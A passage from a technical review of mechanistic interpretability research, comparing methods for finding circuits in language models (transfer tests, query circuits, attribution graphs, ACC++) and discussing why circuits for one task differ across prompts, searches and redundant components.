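The 73% applies only to heads whose output describes the task. The researchers selected a head if, on at least a tenth of the prompts, one of the ten words it promoted most described the task. Earlier studies looked at function-vector heads, which trigger a task without naming it, and found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. Whether the model uses the same mechanism for both can therefore depend on the stage of the computation.

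Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps every edge with its average score, so there is no need to choose a circuit size. Sun measures how similar two of these "soft circuits" are by the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the edges. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight, and computed a soft circuit for each subtask in Gemma 2 2B.

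At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the subtasks fell into about five families, including sums of equally long numbers, sums with a longer first number and sums with a longer second one. At 0.4, they all formed one family. As the threshold approached 1, every subtask became its own family. The number of "different circuits" for addition therefore depends on the threshold, and no threshold is the correct one.

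The families are still informative, because they match differences in behavior. Gemma added a six-digit number to a two-digit number correctly 70% of the time when the longer number came first, but only 47% of the time when it came second. Someone who knows that the order doesn't matter could swap the numbers. However, Sun notes that different soft circuits may carry out the same algorithm.

### Three ways to look up an answer

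Transfer tests can suggest that a model uses several mechanisms without showing what each one does. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three for entity binding. Suppose a prompt lists who loves which food or drink, then asks what Tim loves. With the positional mechanism, the model works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the answer from that group. With the lexical mechanism, it retrieves the answer from the group that contains "Tim". With the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step locates the answer and passes on a pointer to that word, which the final step follows.

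The seemingly roundabout reflexive mechanism makes sense because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so nothing stored at "Tim" can link the name to the drink. If the question is who loves tea, the model therefore cannot find "Tim" by looking for a name labeled with "tea".

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers designed pairs of prompts that separate them. In one pair, the first prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks about Tim. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the first.

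| What the patched vector carries | Answer on the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Position: the second group | jam |
| Word in the question: Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the answer: "pie" | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The patch no longer produced the second prompt's answer, as expected if the vector held a pointer to a word missing from the original prompt. Patching one layer later did make the model answer "cod".

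With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism dominated for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly there. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more for these middle groups. The lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first.

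Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the logit of the candidate answer in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

The indices i_P, i_L and i_R identify the groups that the three mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centered on i_P. Its width σ depends on the position and is larger in the middle of the list. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref also depend on the position.

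The formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma 2 2B, on a scale from 0 to 1. The positional mechanism alone, treated as an exact pointer, scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability. The model's probabilities were averaged over 150 interventions for each combination of indices, so the comparison is weaker evidence about any single prompt. The same general pattern appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

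These results don't easily explain the position variants in the transfer study. If the first and last positions both rely on the positional mechanism, their circuits should be fairly similar, but in Qwen the circuits for the first and eighth positions had the lowest Jaccard similarity, 0.41, compared with 0.60 to 0.76 for neighboring positions. Lists of eight boxes may be too short for the middle positions to cause much trouble, or the positional mechanism may use different edges for early and late positions.

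### Arithmetic by many small rules

In arithmetic, one circuit of large components can contain many mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3 8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Within the MLP blocks, however, about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

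Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active on subtraction problems whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns in one number, such as whether it is even. On "226 − 68 =", several such patterns are present, and the neurons that respond to them each add a little to the logit of 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. The researchers had defined the types after looking at the neurons, so another team might have defined them differently.

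They then removed all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still got many of these problems right because other rules also supported the correct answer. In a second test, they used the numbers in each problem to predict which rules should matter and removed only the neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

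These rules work much like the ReLU switch. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes almost nothing when the result is 40, so the active neurons change from problem to problem. The usual graph of heads and MLP blocks cannot show this change, which may be one reason the arithmetic circuits of Rai and colleagues transferred so well.

### Acting together and taking turns

The three ways of looking up an entity all contribute on the same prompt, and how much each contributes depends on the position of the answer. In the ReLU switch, by contrast, only one of the two routes is active on a given input. Arithmetic falls between these cases, since the effects of several rules add up on each problem but the set of active rules changes from problem to problem.

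The transfer test can fail to distinguish these cases. Suppose two mechanisms contribute to the logit difference on every prompt. The first adds 2 on form A and 1 on form B, while the second adds 1 on form A and 2 on form B. If a circuit can include only one mechanism, the search picks the stronger one on each form. Each circuit then has a faithfulness of 2/3 on its own form and 1/3 on the other. Transfer fails in both directions, even though the model uses both mechanisms on every prompt.

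Allowing a larger circuit helps to show whether both mechanisms contribute on both forms or each contributes on only one. If both contribute on both forms and the circuit is large enough to hold them, the circuits found on A and B would each include both mechanisms and would transfer perfectly. If one mechanism added 3 on form A and nothing on form B, and the other did the reverse, allowing more edges wouldn't help. On either form, the edges of the unused mechanism would score zero, so there would be no reason to add them.

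## What appears when circuits are traced one prompt at a time?

Tracing a separate circuit for every prompt means that any groups of prompts are found from the circuits, rather than chosen beforehand by the researcher as in a transfer test. There are three main ways to do this. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) applies ordinary edge scores to a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs in a modified copy of the model. Franco and colleagues use ACC++ to trace why each attention head attends where it does.

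| | What it intervenes on | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query circuits | Edges of the original model, which take their values from a counterfactual prompt | A counterfactual prompt and several paraphrases | What each edge carries |
| Attribution graphs | Features in a replacement model, with attention held fixed | Trained transcoders | Why heads attend where they do, features that are off, and whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce |
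| ACC++ | Signals that enter one head, which it removes until the head's attention drops | One run of the model and a threshold | What drives the MLP blocks, and the content that heads copy |

### Edge scores from a single prompt

The simplest approach is to run the usual search without the averaging step. Wu and Barez scored edges with EAP-IG on one prompt and its counterfactual, then kept the highest-scoring edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits of 1,000 edges recovered less than half of the model's performance on their own prompts. A task-level circuit of the same size recovered about 65% of the performance on the whole dataset. This figure may be too high because errors in opposite directions can cancel across prompts.

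The method did worse on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style multiple-choice questions. On the astronomy questions, it needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to do better than random edges. Using up to 1,000 gradient steps didn't help. Wu and Barez attribute the poor results to noisy gradients and to scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges work together. An edge that carries something irrelevant can get a high score on one prompt by accident, and averaging over a dataset would dilute that error.

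The usual faithfulness formula is also unreliable here, because it divides by the model's overall effect, which can be tiny or even negative on a single prompt. Wu and Barez therefore use Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF):

NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1)

The symbols mean the same as in the ordinary formula, except that they apply to a single prompt, and m(∅) is the model's performance on the counterfactual prompt. NDF is never below 0, and it equals 1 if the circuit matches the model exactly. It penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally, so ordinary faithfulness scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both give an NDF of 0.8.

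Here are three marketing questions from MMLU. Performance is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| | Model on the question | Model on the counterfactual | Circuit | Ordinary faithfulness | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Question 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
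| Question 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model favored the correct option more strongly when the real question was missing. NDF handles this case sensibly, but it divides by the model's effect, so the circuits for questions 1 and 3 both score 0 even though the first is off by 0.14 and the second by 1.09.

### Picking the best of ten circuits

Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked better on the original prompt than the circuit found on the prompt itself, and they used this in a method called Best-of-N sampling. For each MMLU question, they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases, scored the edges separately on each of the ten versions, and built a circuit of the same size from each set of scores. They then ran all ten circuits on the original question and kept the one with the highest NDF.

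With 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, these circuits reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on MMLU questions. Without paraphrases, circuits needed about 200,000 edges, more than half of the model, to reach the same NDF. Averaging edge scores over the ten versions worked no better than using the original alone, perhaps because it lowered the scores of edges that mattered only for the original wording. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best 5,000-edge circuits reached an NDF of about 0.4 on astronomy questions.

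The counterfactual keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so anything the model does with the options alone is present in both versions. The NDF therefore covers only how the question changes the model's preference among the options. An NDF of 0.6 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 60% of the questions right.

Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same prompt that provides the final score also favors lucky circuits, and a single prompt leaves no held-out data to correct for this. As a control, Wu and Barez picked the best of ten random sets of edges. On astronomy questions, the best set's NDF stayed near 0.2 until the sets exceeded 50,000 edges, so luck alone cannot explain the result. But adding random noise to the original scores, or randomly swapping out some of the chosen edges, also produced small circuits with good scores, though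 not as good as those from paraphrases. Part of the gain therefore comes from trying several similar circuits. The experiment is good evidence that a small set of edges can reproduce much of the model's behavior on a question, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the particular set selected.

The circuits share a core set of edges. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared seven 500-edge circuits: the task-level circuit, the prompt's own circuit, and five from other IOI prompts that served as paraphrases. All seven contained the same 66 edges, and another 23 appeared in every circuit except the prompt's own. But across prompts, the average Jaccard similarity between a prompt's circuit and those of its paraphrases was only about 0.3. Noise in the search could account for much of this low overlap, so it isn't evidence that each wording has its own mechanism.

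Higher NDF was also associated with more effective interventions. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, Wu and Barez compared the best and worst of ten circuits. Setting the gender-related features found in each circuit to zero in the model reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst.

### Attribution graphs and their error nodes

A query circuit shows which components are connected, but not what passes between them. Attribution graphs use transcoder features, rather than components, as nodes. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

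Replacing every MLP block with these features gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest one they built for an 18-layer model, using prompts where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model chose the same next token as the original half the time. This is impressive for a model rebuilt from sparse features, but it is too unreliable to explain any particular answer.

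They therefore adapt the replacement model to each prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the usual method, which holds the attention weights and normalization at their values from the original run and adds an error correction at each layer. If an MLP block outputs 10 in some direction and the features supply 8, the correction is 2. On another prompt where the block also outputs 10, the features might supply 11, making the correction −1. The adapted model matches the original exactly on the prompt it was adapted to.

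The sum that enters each feature is now exactly the sum of its incoming edges:

input to feature j = contributions from features + contributions from input tokens + contributions from error nodes

Each feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight that depends on the prompt. The error nodes hold the corrections. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path can't be traced back past an error node.

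On average, the transcoder's reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even a modest error at each layer can interrupt many paths. In one example graph, about 80% of the input to the important nodes came from non-error nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced all the way back to the prompt. In a graph for a scrambled request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the features related to refusing the request.

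The corrections guarantee the exact match, so the match doesn't show that the replacement model works in the same way as the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which the researchers then test with interventions.

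Some important causes are missing from the graph even when the features are accurate. If a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, the graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt".

The graph also leaves out features that are off, even though their being off can determine the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features for being unable to answer. To find such suppressed features, the researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Similarly, a graph of the ReLU switch at c = 0 would include the route a → h1 → y, but not h2 or the fact that c is keeping h2 off.

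### ACC++: tracing where a head attends

ACC++ starts with the question that attribution graphs leave open, why a head attends to one position rather than another. Franco and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions, such as a Name Mover Head that attends from the final "to" to "Mary".
2. Split the stream at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components, which add up to it.
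3. Split each output further along the directions that this head can read. What one component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals by their estimated effect on the head's attention to "Mary".
5. Remove the highest-ranked signals one by one, recomputing the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
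6. Do the same for signals at the positions the head can attend to. Then repeat the process for each earlier head that sent a signal, until there are no heads left to trace.

The starting points are the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.

The directions in step 3 come from the singular value decomposition of the head's query-key matrix:

W_QK = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each uₖ is a direction the head reads at the position it attends from, and vₖ is the matching direction at the positions it can attend to. The number σₖ is the strength of the match. If o_c is the output of component c at position t, the attention score for position s is then

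score(t, s) = Σ_c Σₖ (o_c · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · xₛ)

Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs of directions, so every earlier component provides 64 candidate signals. Most signals that ACC++ selects use only one direction.

The ranking has to take account of competition between positions. If a signal adds 2 to the scores of both "Mary" and "John" and to every other position, the softmax cancels it out and attention doesn't change. If it adds 2 only to "Mary", attention shifts toward her. ACC++ uses integrated gradients to estimate this effect:

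rank(i) = ∫₀¹ p_M(r) · (cᵢ_M − Σₛ cᵢₛ pₛ(r)) dr

Here cᵢₛ is what signal i adds to the score of position s, M is the position of "Mary", and p(r) are the attention weights when all scores are multiplied by r. The part in parentheses is what the signal adds to Mary's score minus the average it adds across all positions.

The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of positions available to the head. For IOI, Franco and colleagues set k to 2.5, based on where the distribution of attention weights begins to thin out. With 15 positions, the threshold is 0.167, compared with the weight of 0.067 that each position would get if the head attended evenly. A lower k gives larger circuits.

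These are the average circuit sizes for three tasks, compared with ACC, an earlier version of the method:

| Task | Model | Nodes | Edges | Edges with ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 85 | 154 | 639 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 76 | 147 | 354 |
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 87 | 215 | 7,086 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | 45 | 81 | 594 |
| Later year | Pythia-160M | 43 | 88 | 177 |
| Gendered pronoun | GPT-2 small | 27 | 28 | 263 |
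| Gendered pronoun | Pythia-160M | 33 | 52 | 132 |
| Gendered pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 8 | 7 | 806 |

The 85 nodes for IOI in GPT-2 small aren't directly comparable with the 26 heads in the original circuit, because a head can appear as several nodes if it attends between several pairs of positions. ACC++ also doesn't use a counterfactual prompt to filter out what all IOI sentences have in common, so its circuits include signals such as those that mark "Justin" as a proper noun. An ordinary IOI search could miss these signals because its counterfactual prompt has names in the same places.

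To find out what the signals mean, the researchers collected passages in which each signal was strong and had a language model describe the pattern. A second model then judged whether the description fitted each of 20 of these passages and 20 random ones. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the strong passages. By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is lenient, since the judge's median accuracy was 70%, 65% and 60% respectively, where guessing would give 50%.

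### One task, different groups of circuits

Franco and colleagues then traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both name orders, using 100 prompts for each combination. They kept only the prompts that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of edges and the direction each edge used. They then computed the Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) between every two circuits and grouped the closest ones.

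In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters, one for prompts that mention the indirect object first ("Mary and John ... John gave") and one for prompts that mention the subject first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). Wording produced no clear subgroups. In Pythia-160M, wording mattered more than name order, and the circuits formed many smaller clusters. Gemma-2 2B's circuits did not divide cleanly by name order or wording. The separation was weaker when the researchers ignored the directions and compared only edges or only components.

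To study a cluster, they chose as its representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This avoids the blended states that averaging can produce, because the representative is a real circuit from a single prompt. However, the representative alone doesn't show how much the others in the cluster differ from it.

In GPT-2 small, both representatives contain head 9 in layer 9, written (9,9), a Name Mover Head. But at the final "to" token, the combined signals that reach this head in the two representatives point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative). At the positions the head can attend to, the signals have a similarity near zero.

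When the subject comes first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head (8,6) adds a matching signal at "to", and (9,9) attends to "Kelly". The same signal is strong in computer code where "y" follows "x" or "arr2" follows "arr1". When the indirect object comes first, it is not the second item, so head (9,9) relies on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure.

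Here, one component plausibly takes part in two mechanisms, which a list of heads would not show. This also fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the published IOI circuit was more faithful for one name order than the other. But the detailed account compares only two prompts, and language models wrote the descriptions and helped select the paths to show. Swapping the two sets of signals between prompts would be a stronger test.

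Conversely, different heads can carry similar signals. Head (3,2) in one GPT-2 representative and head (4,7) in the other receive nearly the same signals at the positions they attend from. Comparing components alone would make these two circuits look more different than they are.

The Pythia clusters seem less significant. In one pair, the main difference was that "were commuting to the station" contains an extra "to". Head (4,5) marks the second "to" as the one that introduces the recipient. The two circuits are otherwise very similar. A cluster can therefore reflect an incidental problem in the sentence rather than a different way of finding the name.

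### The same sentence in four languages

Franco and colleagues also translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in the multilingual model mGPT. The active heads and MLP blocks were mostly the same in all four languages. Their signals grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, the signals grouped by language but not by name order.

Circuits for related languages were more alike. For each pair of languages, the researchers averaged the distance between circuits for matching prompts and compared it with measures of how different the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 for syntactic differences and 0.88 for distance in the language family tree. In Gemma, the values were 0.80 and 0.84, while four other measures, including geography and pronunciation, showed no significant correlation.

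These correlations rest on only six language pairs, which aren't independent because each language belongs to three of them. English is also the only non-Romance language of the four, and a difference between its circuits and those of the other three could by itself produce a high correlation. Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive, and a test with more language families would be far more informative.

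### Attention is only part of the answer

ACC++ circuits explain where heads attend, but not where the content they copy comes from. When an MLP block sends a signal to a head, ACC++ records the signal but doesn't trace what made the block produce it.

Tracing a single prompt can leave out much of the computation. In one example, Gemma-2 2B is given an English sentence about receiving a book and a card, then the same sentence in French, cut off after "une". The model predicts "carte", French for "card". In the trace, two heads attend from "une" to "card", which makes sense for a translation. Together they supply 19% of the direct contributions to the logit of "carte". Four MLP blocks supply 67%, and the trace doesn't show what those blocks respond to.

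A head can also attend to the right word without being responsible for the answer. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) ablated heads selected by their attention patterns in models with about a billion parameters. In Pythia, removing the heads that attended to the indirect object, as Name Movers do, raised IOI accuracy by 7 percentage points, while removing heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 82 points. The paper concludes that earlier layers compute the answer before the late heads attend to the name. But in OLMo, removing the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 6 points, and the heads that mattered were in later layers.

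ACC++ avoids the simplest form of this mistake because it starts from components that directly affect the answer's logit. Franco and colleagues found that removing the selected signals often changed IOI performance much more than removing random ones. But at each step back through the circuit, ACC++ tests only whether a head's attention falls, so an edge several steps back may have little effect on the answer.

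### Combining traces from many prompts

A circuit traced on one prompt doesn't show which other prompts it covers. If it contains a → h1 → y, for example, the trace alone doesn't reveal that this route depends on c = 0. To find out, researchers have to compare multiple prompts, such as by sorting them by their attribution scores or by tracing each one separately and combining the features afterward.

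Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do the latter. They use the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features, which avoids the replacement error, but they also hold attention fixed. For each neuron on each prompt, they record how much its activation depends on each input token and how much it contributes to each likely output token. Two neurons play similar roles on a prompt if they match in both respects. Averaged over prompts, the similarity of neurons i and j is

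similarity(i, j) = (1/|Cᵢⱼ|) Σ_c 2ab / (a + b)

On a given prompt, two neurons are compared by the cosine similarity of their dependence on the input and by that of their contributions to the output. Negative values are set to zero so that neurons with opposite effects on the output don't count as similar. Neurons are then grouped by these similarities, and a language model describes each group. On questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the groups included one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin".

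The average covers only Cᵢⱼ, the prompts on which both neurons appear in the circuit. The many prompts that don't use a rare mechanism therefore don't dilute the similarity of its neurons, although they would dilute its edge scores in an ordinary search. But two neurons that never appear together, such as h1 and h2 in the switch, have a similarity of zero even if they play the same role on different prompts. The method groups neurons rather than prompts, so it doesn't directly show which prompts share a mechanism.

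Other recent work compares or labels whole graphs. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) trains a classifier to predict from a graph's structure whether a model's answer is true to the documents it was given. Correct answers tended to have deeper, better-connected graphs. This may help detect errors, but two graphs with a similar shape can describe different computations. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping and labeling of features. So far it has covered one model and 15 reference graphs, and the grouping ignores where in the network and the prompt each feature is active.

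Comparing traces is also difficult because features can be narrower than the concepts researchers have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" would be. Two graphs can therefore have different features for what a person would consider the same step.

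The researchers had more success with addition, because they could run all 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99. On 36 + 59, one feature helps produce a sum ending in 5. When they labeled features like this one from sample texts, they sometimes mislabeled them as responding to any sum ending in 5. By running every problem, they found that this feature responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

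## When do two different circuits reflect one mechanism?

Circuits for one task can differ between prompts, between forms of the task, and even between runs of the same search. None of these differences proves that the model has more than one way to compute the answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists three other sources of variation. The search may be noisy, so a second run returns different edges. Several subgraphs may each be enough to reproduce the behavior, so even a noiseless search has to select one. Or the model may contain redundant routes to the answer.

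### Noise in the search

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the noise in EAP and its variants on three tasks and three models. They made 100 new datasets from each original by bootstrap resampling, which draws prompts at random with repetition, and searched for a circuit in each. The circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrases. So a similarity of 0.55 between circuits for two kinds of prompt may be no lower than two searches on the same kind of prompt would give.

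Some of this variation is real. The researchers also patched edges one by one in GPT-2 small, without the gradient approximation, so that each effect was exact for its prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was still about half the mean, whereas with EAP it was often larger than the mean. Separate mechanisms could cause the variation in the exact effects, but so could a single mechanism whose effect is stronger on some prompts than on others.

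The search settings also affect which circuit is found. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with a similarity of 0.086 to the median circuit of the seven combinations tried. These circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, so changing a few edges can greatly reduce the similarity. On IOI, the same model's circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts. Because these circuits reproduce the model's behavior so poorly, their lack of overlap is weak evidence that the model uses different mechanisms.

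More data would reduce the sampling noise but would not help if several circuits fit the behavior equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

### Many subgraphs can do the job

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then ran every possible subgraph as a network of its own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

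The number of explanations rose with the size of the network, from a median of 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. It fell as the network learned more logic gates at once, up to four, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models have far more edges than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. The method learns which edges to keep, and in later searches it penalizes edges from earlier circuits. On IOI, it found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the other name on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041, while two random sets of these sizes would share about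 46. In 20 searches without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit.

Their explanation is that the edges' contributions are roughly additive. A model with over 30,000 edges has an enormous number of subsets, and many of them have nearly the same total contribution. If the model favors the right name by a comfortable margin, small differences in the total don't change its answer.

However, this test is easy to pass because the circuit only has to put one name ahead of the other. It doesn't have to reproduce the size of the model's preference or its treatment of any other word. Chen and colleagues tried two criteria with another method, Edge Pruning. The lowest similarity between two runs was 0.064 when circuits only had to get the answer right, and 0.340 when they had to match the model's whole output distribution. Chen and colleagues think the second criterion merely retains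 edges that have little to do with the task, but it also rules out circuits that get the right answer in a way the model doesn't.

Their smallest circuit may be an example. It has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, the circuit chooses the right name on 86.7% of the prompts. Yet head 7 is one of the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the right name's logit in the full model. Without its query and key inputs, the head probably attends equally to every word. Since it lowers the logits of the words it attends to, it would lower the repeated name's logit twice. The circuit would then be solving IOI by counting names, which would be little evidence of what the head does when its inputs are intact.

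Searches that excluded the three edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%, which made the edges seem indispensable. But when Chen and colleagues searched each name order separately, they found circuits that worked well without them. This could mean that the model has other routes for each order. However, when every prompt has the same name order, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without checking which name is repeated. Splitting a task by context can therefore change the circuit just by making the task easier.

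### Redundant routes and backup heads

Any method that removes one part of a model at a time can miss causes when parts are redundant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains this with a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would be enough to break it. If either rock is removed, the other still breaks the bottle, so by this test neither rock was a cause.

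A network can do the same. Suppose that two components u₁ and u₂ each output 1, and that

y = min(1, u₁ + u₂)

Setting either edge alone, u₁ → y or u₂ → y, to zero leaves y at 1. A search that scores edges separately gives both a score of 0 and discards them. ACDC tests each edge in the graph that remains after earlier removals, so it removes whichever of the two it tests first and must then keep the other. The two testing orders therefore produce circuits with a similarity of 0, although the network is the same.

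In a real model, two routes are rarely exactly equal, and a slight difference between two sets of prompts can decide which edge falls below the threshold. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI with the same threshold, changing only the order of the attention heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true overdetermination in a large language model. Usually several components each contribute to the effect, so removing any one of them measurably changes it. He classes the backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit as preemption instead. In the standard example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. Removing components one at a time reveals the first cause, but the second is detectable only after the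 first is removed.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) turned this into a search method. The method measures how much each head matters in the intact model, measures it again with the three main Name Mover Heads removed, and ranks the heads by the increase. Removing the three heads along with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. The ranking placed a backup head above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablations and 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 40% when other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, so the backups are specific to the Name Movers.

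Researchers have some freedom in choosing which backup heads to include in a circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the exact choice made little difference to their circuit's behavior, so two researchers could publish different lists of heads that work about equally well.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on at all. Instead of deleting an important component's signal, they vary its strength λ from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). If a later component switched on when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. They found roughly a straight line:

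contribution(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 0 and γ = −2 normally contributes −2, which works against the right answer, and contributes 0 once the signal is gone. The ablation therefore makes the component appear to compensate by 2, though it follows the same rule throughout. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of 81 later components had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. On IOI, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, all with negative slopes. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation that the Negative Name Mover Heads push less against the right name once the Name Movers are gone. The lines hold only between −1 and 1, and the response levels off outside that range.

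Backup heads don't show that the model uses different mechanisms on different prompts, whether they are dormant or only held in balance. Their effect appears when researchers ablate the Name Movers, which no ordinary prompt does.

### Copying rare and common words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a larger scale by changing the input in a way that shouldn't change the task. The input is five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The words have no meaningful order, so the model can only copy.

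The researchers sorted words into four bands, from low to very high frequency in the models' training data, and added a control condition that draws words from all four in proportion to their natural frequency. All words were lowercase, and the bands had the same mix of word lengths. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each condition, each time on freshly generated prompts, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results deserve less weight.

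| Pythia model | Similarity within a band | Similarity between bands | Accuracy, rare-word circuits on common words | Accuracy, common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
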